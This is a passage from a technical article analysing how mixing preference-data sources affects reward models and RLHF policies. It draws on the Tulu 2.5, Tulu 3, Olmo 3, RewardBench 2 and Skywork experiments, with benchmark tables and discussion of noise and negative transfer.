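| **PPO, UltraFeedback prompts** | | | | |
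| Average | 62.2 | 61.6 | 62.8 | 61.8 |
| GSM8K | 53.0 | 51.0 | 58.0 | 51.5 |
| Coding | 47.7 | 46.8 | 47.3 | 46.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 26.1 | 25.7 | 26.7 | 31.6 |
| **PPO, mixed prompts** | | | | |
| Average | 61.9 | 60.9 | 62.4 | 61.1 |
| GSM8K | 54.5 | 50.5 | 56.5 | 52.0 |
| Coding | 47.8 | 43.8 | 48.4 | 44.9 |

At 13B, the mix improved every RewardBench category, especially safety. The model trained on UltraFeedback scored 52.2 percent on safety, barely better than guessing, while the model trained on the mix scored 85.9 percent. Much of this gain probably came from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness, which had tied with Nectar for the best safety score in the DPO comparison.

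The total gain of 18.8 points overstates what mixing can do, because the baseline was weak. RewardBench's Chat category is easy, yet the 13B model trained on UltraFeedback got only 74.3 percent of it right. Ai2 later trained an 8B model based on Llama 3 on the same dataset. It scored 95.3 on Chat and averaged 73.6 over the four main categories, compared with 60.2 for the 13B model, according to Ai2's *Model Card for Llama 3 Tulu V2 8B RM*. A developer starting from a better base model would have had less to gain from mixing.

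The mix also has 4.3 times as many pairs as UltraFeedback. Each reward model made one pass over its data in batches of 512, so training took about 508 steps on the mix and 119 on UltraFeedback. Some of the improvement at 13B may therefore come from longer training, which more pairs from any decent source could have provided. Training a reward model on 60,908 pairs drawn from the mix would have separated the effect of longer training from the effect of mixing sources.

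In best-of-16 sampling, the 13B mix model's advantage was much smaller. Random picks would have averaged about 51, while the UltraFeedback model's picks averaged 56.9 and the mix model's averaged 58.3. The two models' picks scored the same on both coding benchmarks and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, where the 6,949 math pairs in the mix brought no visible benefit. The mix model did better on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning puzzles (54.3 against 50.0), and on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check (50.3 against 47.1).

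### Did StackExchange hurt the larger model?

At 70B, the mix barely changed the overall RewardBench score, but it raised Safety by 19.6 points and lowered Reasoning by 8.9 and Chat Hard by 8.3. The 70B model trained on the mix also scored 12.2 points lower on Reasoning than the 13B model trained on the same data.

Most of RewardBench's Reasoning category is code, so Ivison and colleagues suspected the StackExchange pairs. Votes on forum answers are noisy labels. A larger model has more capacity to fit the details of its training data, including errors, so noise that a 13B model mostly ignores could mislead a 70B one. The best-of-16 results fit this idea loosely. At 70B the mix lowered the two coding scores by 1.8 and 2.9 points and left GSM8K about the same. It also lowered instruction following, however, which the hypothesis doesn't explain. (The published scores for individual benchmarks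 imply an average of 59.6 for this model, a point below the reported 60.6, so the mix may have done slightly more harm than the table shows.)

Ivison and colleagues didn't test this hypothesis directly by training a 70B model on the mix without StackExchange, and later evidence makes it look doubtful. Ai2's *Model Card for Llama 3.1 Tulu V2 8B RM* reports Reasoning scores for two reward models trained on UltraFeedback alone, 74.7 for the 8B model and 62.3 for the 70B. That 12.4-point drop occurred without StackExchange data and is as large as the one between the 13B and 70B mix models. The corresponding Llama 3 models showed no drop, scoring 82.1 and 82.7. Large reward models seem to vary a great deal in this category for reasons unrelated to forum data, perhaps because of how developers set up the training.

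StackExchange also did well in a much larger experiment. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained 7B reward models on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. Training on StackExchange gave an average RewardBench score of 84.4, compared with 77.0 for Reddit and 69.0 for Quora. They then trained models of up to 72B on 15 million StackExchange pairs. As the data grew, the 72B model's loss fell on all their code and math tests, while the 7B model's loss rose on one of the two code tests. The larger model thus benefited more from the forum data, the reverse of the pattern Ivison and colleagues proposed. These results show that forum votes aren't inherently bad for large reward models, but the 60,908 StackExchange pairs in the Tulu mix may still have been harmful, since *WorldPM* used newer base models and hundreds of times more StackExchange data.

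### What reached the policy

Policies trained with PPO against the mix models had lower average scores than those trained against the UltraFeedback models. With UltraFeedback prompts, the average fell from 62.2 to 61.6 for the 13B reward models and from 62.8 to 61.8 for the 70B ones. On GSM8K, the policy trained against the 70B mix model scored 6.5 points lower.

These differences are close to the noise. Ivison and colleagues report two scores for the same 13B UltraFeedback setup, 62.2 in one comparison and 61.7 in another, and that gap is nearly as large as the apparent effect of the mix. The GSM8K scores are all multiples of half a point, which suggests that the test used 200 questions. If so, the fall from 58.0 to 51.5 is 13 questions, and the standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 5 points.

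Still, the mix gave a lower average, a lower GSM8K score and a lower coding score than UltraFeedback in all four comparisons, which cover two sizes of reward model and two sets of PPO prompts. For the second set of prompts, Ivison and colleagues collected 20,000 math and 20,000 coding prompts, pooled them with UltraFeedback's and drew 60,908 at random. The results come from only two reward models trained on the mix, so they are weaker evidence than four independent trials, but they still make it unlikely that the mix gave the policy a substantial benefit in math or code.

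The exception is AlpacaEval 2, where the 70B mix model raised the policy's win rate from 26.7 to 31.6. Relying on this benchmark alone is risky. When Ivison and colleagues trained their best policy for longer, its AlpacaEval 2 score kept rising while its GSM8K and IFEval scores peaked and fell. Nathan Lambert, a co-author, wrote in Interconnects' *RLHF roundup* that the PPO models scored well on AlpacaEval but were "extremely yappy and a little unhinged".

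An 18.8-point gain on RewardBench did not improve the policy, partly because much of the gain was in safety and the policy was already safe. It scored 91.8 on safety both before and after PPO against the 13B UltraFeedback model, even though that reward model could barely distinguish good refusals from bad ones. The prompts also favored the UltraFeedback models, which had trained on them. But when Ivison and colleagues added math and code prompts, the mix models fell further behind on average, even though a reward model with broader training should have an advantage on unfamiliar prompts.

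Those extra prompts didn't help the UltraFeedback models either. The average scores of policies trained with those models fell by 0.3 and 0.4 points, despite small gains in coding. In a further run with a Llama 3 policy and a 70B UltraFeedback reward model, the mixed prompts cut the average from 65.8 to 58.9. Prompts aimed at a single test worked better. Both 70B reward models significantly improved the policy's math when the prompts came from GSM8K's training set, and the best result was 62 percent, up from 46 before PPO. For math, the choice of policy prompts mattered more here than the choice of reward model sources.

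Later studies confirm that a reward model with a better benchmark score often doesn't produce a better policy. Malik and colleagues found that PPO gave similar results with reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among top reward models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse policies. This may be partly because accuracy measures only whether a reward model ranks two answers in the right order. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), the most accurate reward model was not necessarily the best one to train against, because a policy also learns poorly when its answers all get nearly the same score.

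### UltraFeedback against a mixture on newer models

All the mix results above come from Llama 2 reward models, and Ivison and colleagues list the narrow range of base models as a limitation. *WorldPM* includes a similar comparison on Qwen2.5, a 2024 model family from Alibaba. It compares reward models trained on about 100,000 UltraFeedback pairs with reward models trained on a mixture of about 800,000 pairs from RLHFlow, the group behind *RLHF Workflow*. The figures below are for models without the StackExchange pretraining.

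| Measure | 7B, UltraFeedback | 7B, mixture | 72B, UltraFeedback | 72B, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, mean of four categories | 82.8 | 86.0 | 89.4 | 88.2 |
| RewardBench Safety | 89.1 | 86.0 | 89.1 | 84.2 |
| RewardBench Reasoning | 83.2 | 94.1 | 95.7 | 96.3 |
| RM-Bench Math | 70.2 | 76.0 | 71.6 | 87.5 |
| RM-Bench Code | 57.0 | 61.4 | 65.8 | 71.9 |
| Best-of-64, Arena-Hard | 67.9 | 72.4 | 89.2 | 90.4 |
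| Best-of-64, AlpacaEval | 46.2 | 53.2 | 60.0 | 65.5 |

As in Tulu 2.5, the mixture raised the small model's RewardBench average but did little for the large model's. The category results were the reverse of those in Tulu 2.5. Here the mixture lowered safety scores and raised math and code scores at both sizes, with the largest gain in math at 72B. This is consistent with the sources, since the RLHFlow pool has many reasoning tasks and little safety data, whereas the Tulu mix was nearly a quarter HH-RLHF and less than 3 percent math. So it isn't generally true that large reward models gain little from added sources.

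Reward models trained on the mixture also selected better answers in best-of-64 sampling at both sizes, although the judges on these two benchmarks are language models. Wang and colleagues didn't train policies against these reward models, so the comparison can't show whether PPO would have kept the gains. Like the original comparison, it also can't separate the effect of mixing sources from the effect of more data, because the mixture was eight times the size of the UltraFeedback set.

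## What did the Tulu 3 and RewardBench 2 experiments find about mixing sources?

After Tulu 2.5, Ai2 tuned a preference mixture for its Tulu 3 models by training policies with DPO, and most of the sources it tried changed the average score by less than a point. For RewardBench 2, it trained reward models on the Tulu 3 mixture, the Skywork collection, and both together. Using both gave the highest average on that benchmark for every base model compared. But adding the Skywork pairs to the Tulu 3 mixture did little to improve the answers the reward models selected or the policies trained against them.

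### Building the Tulu 3 mix

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of chat models based on Meta's Llama 3.1. Training had three stages: supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example answers, then DPO on preference pairs, then reinforcement learning against verifiers. The mixing experiments were in the DPO stage, so they trained policies.

Most sources in the Tulu 3 mix differ mainly in their prompts. For each prompt, Lambert and colleagues drew answers from four models in a large pool and had GPT-4o rate every answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest mean rating became the preferred one, and a random lower-rated answer became the rejected one. Changing the source in this mix mostly changes the kind of task, whereas in the Tulu 2.5 experiments it usually changed the labeler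 too.

Tulu 3 started with 116,355 pairs on prompts the policy had already seen during SFT. It then added other prompt sources, trained 8B policies on the candidate mixes, and compared the policies' average scores on development benchmarks for knowledge, reasoning, math, code, instruction following, chat and safety. The final 8B mix has 271,409 pairs.

| Prompt source | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
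| SFT prompts, answers from other models | 96,911 | 35.7% |
| Older instructions with constraints added (IF-augmented) | 65,530 | 24.1% |
| UltraFeedback prompts, cleaned | 41,635 | 15.3% |
| Synthetic prompts with constraints (Persona IF) | 19,890 | 7.3% |
| SFT prompts, one answer from the Tulu 3 SFT model | 19,444 | 7.2% |
| WildChat prompts already used in SFT | 17,207 | 6.3% |
| WildChat prompts that contain constraints (WildChat IF) | 10,792 | 4.0% |

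WildChat is a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The three instruction-following (IF) sources make up 35 percent of the mix. No source is devoted to math or code, although the SFT prompts include both. The experiments varied which sources were included, and each source's share followed from its size. For the 70B policy, Lambert and colleagues dropped Persona IF and added 82,783 WildChat pairs on prompts left out of SFT.

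DPO on the best mix beat DPO on UltraFeedback by 1.8 points at 8B and 3.3 points at 70B. In Tulu 2.5, by contrast, policies trained against the mix reward models did slightly worse than those trained against the UltraFeedback reward models. Lambert and colleagues suspect that UltraFeedback's answers, which come mainly from older models, were too weak for the 70B policy to learn much from. They also kept the prompts of UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2 and a third dataset, replaced the answers and labels with new ones from their pipeline, and got better policies from the new versions. Some of the best mix's advantage over UltraFeedback may therefore come from newer answers rather than from mixing.

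### How much of the difference is noise?

The averages in the published table of mixes run from 60.54 to 62.27. Some of its rows differ by a single source, which allows these comparisons:

| Source added | Average without it | Average with it |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat IF | 60.87 | 61.59 |
| UltraFeedback prompts, new answers | 61.59 | 61.83 |
| WildChat prompts not used in SFT | 61.59 | 61.76 |
| Daring Anteater, a general instruction dataset | 61.59 | 61.29 |
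| WildChat prompts used in SFT | 61.83 | 62.27 or 61.25 |
| Persona IF | 62.27 or 61.25 | 61.99 |

The last two rows have two possible values because two mixes appear to have identical ingredients but scored 62.27 and 61.25. They may differ in a detail that the table omits, such as the data version. If they are repeat runs, chance can move the average by a point, more than half of the table's range. In seed tests on the SFT models, five 8B runs that differed only in random seed scored between 59.8 and 60.1, while three 70B runs scored between 70.0 and 72.6.

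At least one published conclusion depends on which of the two scores is right. Lambert and colleagues report that adding only the WildChat prompts used in SFT worked better than also adding the unused ones. The larger mix scored 61.55, so this conclusion holds only if the smaller mix scored 62.27 rather than 61.25. The ingredients of the final 8B mix match the row that scored 61.99 rather than the top row. The 61.99 mix includes Persona IF and gave better instruction following.

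The learning rate could also change which mix scored higher. At a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, a 70B policy averaged 72.74 with a simpler four-source mix and 71.14 with the mix that Lambert and colleagues eventually chose. At 2 × 10⁻⁷, it averaged 71.17 with the simpler mix and 74.35 with the chosen one. Testing only at the higher rate would have led to rejecting the better mix. In earlier tests with UltraFeedback alone, changing the settings of one DPO variant moved the average from 46.8 to 57.3, six times the range across the whole mixing table.

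Adding prompts helped, but adding more pairs for each prompt did not. Lambert and colleagues expanded UltraFeedback from 64,000 pairs to 383,000 by pairing up more of the four answers to each prompt, and the average score hardly changed. Scores on GSM8K, AlpacaEval and the reading test DROP fell slightly. In pools such as the one in *RLHF Workflow*, these extra pairs raise UltraFeedback's weight relative to the other sources while adding little new information.

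### Math and code pairs that didn't help

Lambert and colleagues also made synthetic preference data for instruction following, math, and code by having a language model write prompts from the point of view of invented people. They added each set to the pairs on SFT prompts. The instruction-following set raised both the average score and the score on its target benchmark, IFEval. The math and code sets did not raise scores on their target benchmarks and slightly lowered the average, so neither went into the final mix.

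The successful set had unusually precise pairs, in which the rejected answer broke a single constraint. GPT-4o rewrote each prompt to relax one constraint, such as a word limit, and an answer to the relaxed prompt became the rejected answer to the original. Checking labels by program was less effective. Lambert and colleagues generated over 66,000 more IF-augmented pairs and kept the roughly 26,000 whose preferred answer passed an automatic check, but these raised IFEval by only about a point and slightly lowered the average.

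Ai2 had a similar problem with its next generation of models. The experiments in *Olmo 3* (2025) also trained policies with DPO. The team started with 100,000 pairs sampled almost evenly across many prompt sources, then tried mixes in which half the pairs came from that sample and half from a single domain. Adding code prompts this way lowered the code scores. The team's explanation is that a prompt's domain doesn't guarantee a useful difference between the two answers. If both answers to a coding prompt are good, the policy may learn nothing about code from the pair, or may learn to favor some irrelevant difference such as length.

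Experiments on the answers support this explanation. The starting policy averaged 51.9, and DPO on the preference data from the previous generation, OLMo 2, raised it to 55.5. Updating the pipeline with a better judge and stronger models to write the answers gave 55.4. Making sure that weak models also wrote some answers gave 56.3, and always rejecting the lowest-rated answer gave 57.4. A much simpler method, which dropped the judge and preferred a 32B Qwen3 model's answer over a 0.6B model's, did just as well at 57.6. Combining these pairs with the judged ones gave 60.4. Changing how the answers were paired therefore had a larger effect here than any single prompt source had in the Tulu 3 table.

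The final data for the Olmo 3 chat model includes about 22,000 persona math prompts and 4,600 persona Python prompts from the same families that Tulu 3 had tried, but with new answers. Tulu 3's persona math and code pairs may therefore have failed because of their answers rather than their prompts.

A large gap between the two models isn't enough, though. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports DPO results for a 1.5B Qwen2 model on five datasets, each with answers from one stronger and one weaker model. Across the five datasets, the model's average score rose by a mean of only 0.55 points, compared with 3.18 for an OLMo 2 preference mix. A 2B Gemma model also gained more from the mix than from such pairs. Answers from many models seem to provide a benefit that answers from a single pair can't.

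To choose the final proportions, the Olmo 3 team used its results to design nine mixes by hand, and these beat the near-even sample. The best amount of data also varied by task. Scores on AlpacaEval and a logic puzzle benchmark stopped improving at about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while scores on AIME 2024, a math competition, were still rising. The team therefore tuned the proportions and the total size separately.

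### Reward models on Tulu and Skywork data

None of the experiments above compared mixes by training reward models on them. Lambert and colleagues trained the Tulu 3 reward model only once, on a DPO mix from partway through development, and did not try to tune it. Policies trained with PPO against this model had slightly lower average scores than those trained with DPO. PPO took about 28 hours on two machines, compared with 4 hours on one for DPO, so they ran most of their preference experiments with DPO.

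For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues compared the sources directly by training about 120 Bradley–Terry reward models from several base models, with three learning rates and one to three passes over the data. Each model was trained on the Tulu 3 8B mix (about 270,000 pairs), the Skywork pairs (about 80,000) or both. The combined set is 77 percent Tulu 3 pairs and 23 percent Skywork pairs.

| Base model | Data | Factuality | Focus | Safety | Math | Precise IF | Ties | Average |
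|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 74.3 | 71.3 | 81.1 | 62.3 | 35.6 | 56.1 | 63.5 |
| | Skywork | 62.9 | 93.7 | 88.0 | 60.7 | 37.5 | 57.5 | 66.7 |
| | Both | 73.3 | 88.9 | 89.8 | 57.9 | 38.8 | 60.6 | 68.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 75.4 | 76.2 | 86.7 | 63.9 | 45.0 | 69.1 | 69.4 |
| | Skywork | 62.5 | 92.3 | 92.0 | 66.7 | 38.1 | 71.1 | 70.5 |
| | Both | 74.3 | 90.7 | 89.6 | 61.7 | 44.4 | 76.4 | 72.8 |
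| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | Tulu | 69.1 | 76.0 | 78.4 | 64.5 | 31.9 | 62.4 | 63.7 |
| | Skywork | 60.6 | 83.4 | 83.6 | 71.6 | 31.9 | 56.0 | 64.5 |
| | Both | 74.7 | 81.4 | 79.8 | 71.6 | 44.4 | 87.6 | 73.3 |
| Tulu 3 70B SFT | Tulu | 79.6 | 63.2 | 83.1 | 65.6 | 32.5 | 73.1 | 66.2 |
| | Both | 80.8 | 77.8 | 86.9 | 67.8 | 36.9 | 83.1 | 72.2 |

Each row shows the best run for that base model and dataset across all seeds and settings. Two rows can therefore differ in learning rate or number of passes as well as in data, and combinations with more runs were more likely to get a high score by chance. Runs with the same listed settings differed by about a point.

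Reward models trained on both sources scored higher than those trained on either one, even when the single-source models made two passes over their data. With Tulu 3 8B SFT as the base, one pass and the same learning rate, the Tulu data scored 60.0 and 59.1 in two runs, Skywork scored 65.6, and both together scored 67.9. Two passes over the Tulu data scored only 63.5, despite covering about 540,000 pairs, compared with 350,000 for one pass over both sources. Two passes over Skywork, the number that Liu and colleagues used for their own reward models, scored 66.7. Longer training therefore doesn't easily explain the gain, which makes this better evidence for mixing than the Tulu 2.5 results, where the mix reward models had more training.

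### Which source helps which category?

The Tulu data was better for factuality in every comparison, by 8.5 to 12.9 points in the table. GPT-4o rated the Tulu answers for truthfulness and honesty, which probably helped. GPT-4o also helped label the factuality category of RewardBench 2, so some of the advantage may come from agreement with its particular judgments.

Skywork was better for safety and much better for focus, where it led by 22 points with Tulu 3 8B SFT. Using both sources kept most of the strengths of each. The reward model trained on both scored within a point of the Tulu-only model on factuality and recovered nearly four-fifths of Skywork's lead on focus, even though Skywork supplied less than a quarter of the pairs. This fits the earlier example of a model that can tell domains apart and so doesn't have to get worse in one to improve in another.

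These average gains are spread unevenly across categories. Qwen gained 8.8 points from using both sources instead of Skywork alone, but 5.3 of those points came from the Ties category, which has only 102 prompts, and its safety and focus scores fell.

Combining the two sources had no consistent effect on math scores. With Tulu 3 8B SFT, training on both gave a math score of 57.9, compared with 62.3 for the Tulu data alone and 60.7 for Skywork alone. The category has 183 questions, so the drop from 62.3 is about eight questions. Changing only the learning rate and number of passes on the Tulu data moved the math score between 51.9 and 62.3. Using both sources also gave the lowest math score with Llama, but it tied for the highest with Qwen and helped at 70B. This evidence is too weak to conclude that the two sources interfere with each other in math.

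For math, the base model mattered more than the data. Reward models trained on both sources scored from 57.9 with Tulu 3 8B SFT to 71.6 with Qwen, while changing the data on any one base moved the score by at most 7.1 points. The 7B Qwen reward model beat the best 70B one, a Llama model that scored 69.9. Malik and colleagues note that Qwen's chat models are also strong at math. A developer whose reward model is weak in math may therefore gain more from changing the base model than from adding math pairs.

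The base model also affected the overall average. On the combined data, a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B before any chat training averaged 64.9, compared with 72.8 for one built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Better data can make a larger difference. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that a later reward model, based on Llama 3.1 8B and trained on a far larger curated collection, scored 86.5 on RewardBench 2.

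These experiments give little evidence about the right proportions. Malik and colleagues report that subsampling the two datasets produced worse reward models than using the full combination, which had a 77 to 23 split. Cutting the Tulu data to the size of Skywork would change both the proportions and the amount of data. Adjusting the loss factors while keeping every pair would have isolated the effect of the weights.

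### Did the gains reach the policy?

Malik and colleagues also tested some of the reward models on other benchmarks, in best-of-16 sampling and in PPO. The four below all started from Tulu 3 8B SFT and trained for one epoch at the same learning rate. The same SFT model generated the best-of-16 answers and was the starting policy for PPO.

| Training data | RewardBench 2 | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Best-of-16 | PPO |
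|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu, one run | 60.0 | 78.8 | 66.9 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Tulu, another run | 59.1 | 78.7 | 67.3 | 53.0 | 60.3 |
| Skywork | 65.6 | 87.1 | 66.1 | 49.2 | 58.5 |
| Both | 67.9 | 85.9 | 68.4 | 53.8 | 60.4 |

Adding Skywork to the Tulu data raised the RewardBench 2 score by about 8 points and the original RewardBench score by about 7. It raised the best-of-16 and PPO averages by less than a point, about the same as the difference between the two Tulu runs. Adding the Tulu data to Skywork lowered the original RewardBench score by 1.2 points but improved best-of-16 by 4.6 and PPO by 1.9.

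The Tulu data had an advantage in these downstream tests because some of its pairs contain answers from a Tulu 3 SFT model and the PPO prompts came from the Tulu mix. Malik and colleagues attribute the weaker PPO results of the Skywork reward models to the mismatch between their training prompts and the PPO prompts. Even so, a developer relying only on the original RewardBench would have chosen Skywork alone, which was the worst of the three options for selecting answers from this policy.

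### Do DPO ablations carry over to reward models?

There are good reasons to expect some agreement between DPO and reward model experiments, because the two methods use the same kind of loss. DPO replaces the reward model's score for an answer with

β × log(probability under the policy / probability under the starting policy)

where β is a constant that controls how far the policy can move. A pair's margin is again the difference between two such scores, and its influence on training again shrinks as the margin grows. Contradictory labels should therefore add noise to both kinds of training.

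DPO and PPO also gave fairly similar results on policies. In Tulu 2.5, five sources ranked in the same order under both methods. In the RewardBench 2 experiments, the starting policy averaged 54.1, and DPO on the Tulu mix raised this to 60.3. PPO reached 59.5 to 60.7 with reward models trained on the same mix and built on the policy's own starting model, excluding those deliberately trained on flipped labels. With a reward model trained on that mix but built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, PPO reached only 56.4, so the agreement depends on the reward model's base model as well as the data.

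Lambert and colleagues chose the Tulu mix because it worked well for DPO. But when Malik and colleagues compared it with Skywork on five 7B and 8B base models, Skywork scored higher on RewardBench 2 with all five, despite having less than a third as many pairs. The Tulu mix did better downstream, in best-of-16 sampling. DPO results may therefore have been a reasonable guide to the reward model's usefulness but not to its benchmark score, though this comparison covers only one pair of datasets.

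Findings about the amount of data are less likely to carry over from DPO to reward models. With DPO, a policy's performance can peak and then fall as more pairs are added, as it did on some tasks in the Olmo 3 experiments. Reward models, by contrast, got worse when Malik and colleagues trained them on fewer pairs.

The advice to pair very good answers with very bad ones may not carry over to reward models either. A reward model would quickly learn to separate a 32B model's answers from a 0.6B model's, and those pairs would then contribute little to the gradient. It might also learn to recognize the larger model's style instead of better answers. In use, it has to rank answers from the same policy, which are usually much closer in quality. The Olmo 3 experiments used such pairs only to train policies, so their effect on reward models remains to be tested.

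Saving compute isn't a strong reason to use DPO as a substitute for reward model training. DPO training of the final Tulu 3 8B model took 80 GPU-hours, while an 8B reward model took Malik and colleagues 64 GPU-hours per pass. PPO takes far more compute, at about two days on 16 GPUs per run. A developer choosing a mixture for a reward model can train reward models on the candidate mixes, with more than one seed each, and compare them by best-of-N on answers from the intended policy before running any PPO.

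## When does adding a preference source make a reward model worse?

Adding a source to the training mixture usually raises a reward model's average benchmark score or leaves it about the same, but it can lower the score in a particular domain, which researchers call negative transfer. To test for this, a developer trains two reward models on otherwise identical mixtures, one with the new source and one without it, using the same base model and settings. If the model trained with the new source scores lower in some domain, and the gap is larger than the variation between repeat runs of the same setup, the source has caused negative transfer there.

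### Four causes and their tests

The simplest cause is wrong labels. If a source often marks the worse answer as preferred, the reward model learns to score such answers too highly, or learns slowly because the labels contradict each other. To check, a developer can correct the suspect labels and retrain on the same prompts and answers. If performance recovers, the wrong labels caused the drop. Deleting the suspect pairs is a weaker test because it also removes their prompts and answers and makes the dataset smaller.

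A source can also do harm when all its labels are right, if it teaches the model a surface cue that misleads it elsewhere, as in the earlier example of answer length in chat and math. Relabeling wouldn't help, but the developer can balance the source by picking pairs so that the longer answer wins half the time, without changing the number of pairs. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) uses a related design, with six training sets of 30,000 pairs from HH-RLHF that differ in how many samples fit a potentially misleading pattern. RM-Bench is a quicker check, because a model that relies on style does well on its easy comparisons and badly on its hard ones.

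*Skywork-Reward-V2* contains a likely example of such a cue. Its team trained a separate reward model on each of 39 open datasets. The model trained on about 100,000 Chatbot Arena votes was the most accurate on a test of human preferences, at 69.4 percent, but scored only 58.4 on RM-Bench, where most of the others scored above 65.

Dilution happens when training length is fixed and a large new source crowds out a small useful one. Suppose a model trains on 10,000 math pairs twice, for a total of 20,000 pairs. If the developer adds 90,000 chat pairs and still stops after 20,000, the model sees only about 2,000 math pairs. The developer can check for this by keeping the chat pairs and training until the model has again seen each math pair twice. If its accuracy on math doesn't recover, something in the chat pairs is harmful.

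Finally, the source's answers may differ from those the reward model will later score. A reward model trained on answers from many old chatbots may rank those well but rank sixteen similar answers from one strong policy poorly. To test this, the developer can keep the source's prompts and labeler, replace its answers with new ones from the policy, and retrain. If the retrained reward model selects better answers from that policy, the old answers were the problem.

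Few published studies run any of these tests. For instance, the Tulu 2.5 team didn't retrain its 70B reward model with corrected labels to test the suggestion that wrong labels from StackExchange votes had harmed it.

### Skywork's selected pairs against larger pools

Liu and colleagues used RewardBench to compare three training sets for the first Skywork reward models: their selection of 81,973 pairs, the pool of about 378,000 pairs from which they selected them, and the *RLHF Workflow* pool, which they put at about 700,000 pairs.

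| Base model | Training pairs | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | *RLHF Workflow*, 700K | 98.0 | 67.3 | 89.4 | 93.0 | 86.9 |
| | Full Skywork pool, 378K | 94.6 | 84.5 | 91.5 | 96.5 | 91.8 |
| | Skywork selection, 80K | 95.8 | 87.3 | 90.6 | 96.2 | 92.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | *RLHF Workflow*, 700K | 97.5 | 71.7 | 90.0 | 93.4 | 88.1 |
| | Full Skywork pool, 378K | 94.4 | 87.5 | 91.9 | 96.7 | 92.6 |
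| | Skywork selection, 80K | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 | 93.8 |

Adding the rest of the Skywork pool, about 296,000 pairs, to the selected pairs more than quadrupled the data but slightly lowered the average score, by 0.7 points for Llama and 1.2 for Gemma. Chat Hard scores fell most, while Reasoning scores rose slightly.

Training length complicates the comparison. Liu and colleagues made two passes over the 378,000 pairs, which they say matched the number of updates in the other runs. That can be true for the *RLHF Workflow* pool, since one pass over it covers about as many pairs as two passes over the 378,000. But two passes over the selection cover only about 164,000 pairs, so the full-pool models trained for more than four times as long, and overtraining could explain their lower Chat Hard scores. Both sets of models saw each selected pair twice, so the lower scores can't come from too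 little exposure to those pairs. That rules out one form of the dilution by Magpie that Liu and colleagues had worried about.

The *RLHF Workflow* models scored about 16 to 17 points lower on Chat Hard than the full-pool models, and about 3 points higher on Chat. This isn't negative transfer, because the two pools contain different sources. One likely reason for the Chat Hard gap is OffsetBias, a source in the Skywork pool with 8,504 pairs whose rejected answers look well written but contain specific errors. Chat Hard tests whether a model is fooled by such answers, and the *RLHF Workflow* pool has no source dedicated to them.

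Deleting pairs later raised the scores further. RewardBench's maintainers warned that about 5,000 prompts in the Skywork selection might overlap with the benchmark. When Liu and colleagues removed the overlapping pairs and retrained, the average score rose from 92.5 to 93.1 for Llama and from 93.8 to 94.3 for Gemma, even though removing training data that resembles the test should lower a model's score. They suspect that ArmoRM had labeled many of these pairs with preferences that differed from those RewardBench measures. However, the new runs also used early stopping, and the team didn't relabel the pairs or delete 5,000 others at random for comparison.

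More filtering, by hand and with several language models, cut the selection to 66,000 pairs and raised the averages to 94.9 and 96.3. Adding 20,000 carefully chosen pairs from the discarded Magpie data raised them to 95.5 and 96.8. Magpie evidently held useful pairs as well as harmful ones, so lowering the weight of the whole source would have reduced the influence of the useful pairs too. Liu and colleagues caution that scores this high may reflect overfitting to RewardBench.

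### Adding millions of pairs

*Skywork-Reward-V2* tested additions on a much larger scale, using an early 16-million-pair version of its collection. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the seed data produced almost no gain, while adding curated pairs raised scores steadily.

Curation ran in rounds. Annotators labeled some pairs using search engines and other tools, and language models labeled many more, with similar human-labeled pairs as examples. The team then either removed the pairs whose original labels appeared wrong or reversed those labels. For comparison, it repeated the process without human labels, relying on a reward model and language model judges. The table gives average scores over six benchmarks.

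| Treatment of suspect pairs | Seed data | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the original labels | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Remove, with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| Reverse the labels, with human guidance | 73.0 | 83.0 |
| Remove, without human guidance | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Reverse the labels, without human guidance | 70.5 | 74.5 |

Reversing labels leaves the prompts and answers unchanged, so it directly tests whether the labels are wrong. With human guidance, restoring the removed pairs with reversed labels raised the score from 79.0 to 83.0, so the pairs were useful and the problem was their original labels.

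Without human guidance, reversal hardly helped, probably because weaker filters pick the wrong pairs to reverse. People who checked samples agreed with 92 percent of the reversals chosen by the two reward models in the full pipeline, but only 57 percent of those chosen by an older Skywork reward model. At 57 percent, reversal introduces about three wrong labels for every four it corrects.

The uncurated pairs mostly wasted training rather than making the model worse. Bad data can do more harm when it makes up a larger share of the mixture, as Driss and colleagues found with votes Arena had flagged as coming from bots or adversarial users.

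### Which pairs do the harm?

Some of the most detailed evidence on individual pairs comes from policies trained with DPO. Djuhera and colleagues used FsfairX, a reward model from the *RLHF Workflow* team, to score both answers in every pair of their five open datasets. In four of the datasets, including UltraFeedback and the Tulu 3 mixture, the preferred answer scored higher in only 70 to 80 percent of pairs. It scored higher more often in Code-Preference-Pairs, perhaps because a bug is easier to recognize than a slightly less helpful reply.

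They then dropped the conflicting pairs and trained policies on the rest. The average score over 14 benchmarks rose by 0.5 to 1.5 points for all five datasets and both base models, even though most datasets had lost at least a fifth of their pairs. Some of the dropped pairs may have been near ties rather than errors, and the study has no comparison with random deletion. A new reward model trained on the filtered pairs would also tend to inherit FsfairX's mistakes, as with ArmoRM and the Magpie pairs.

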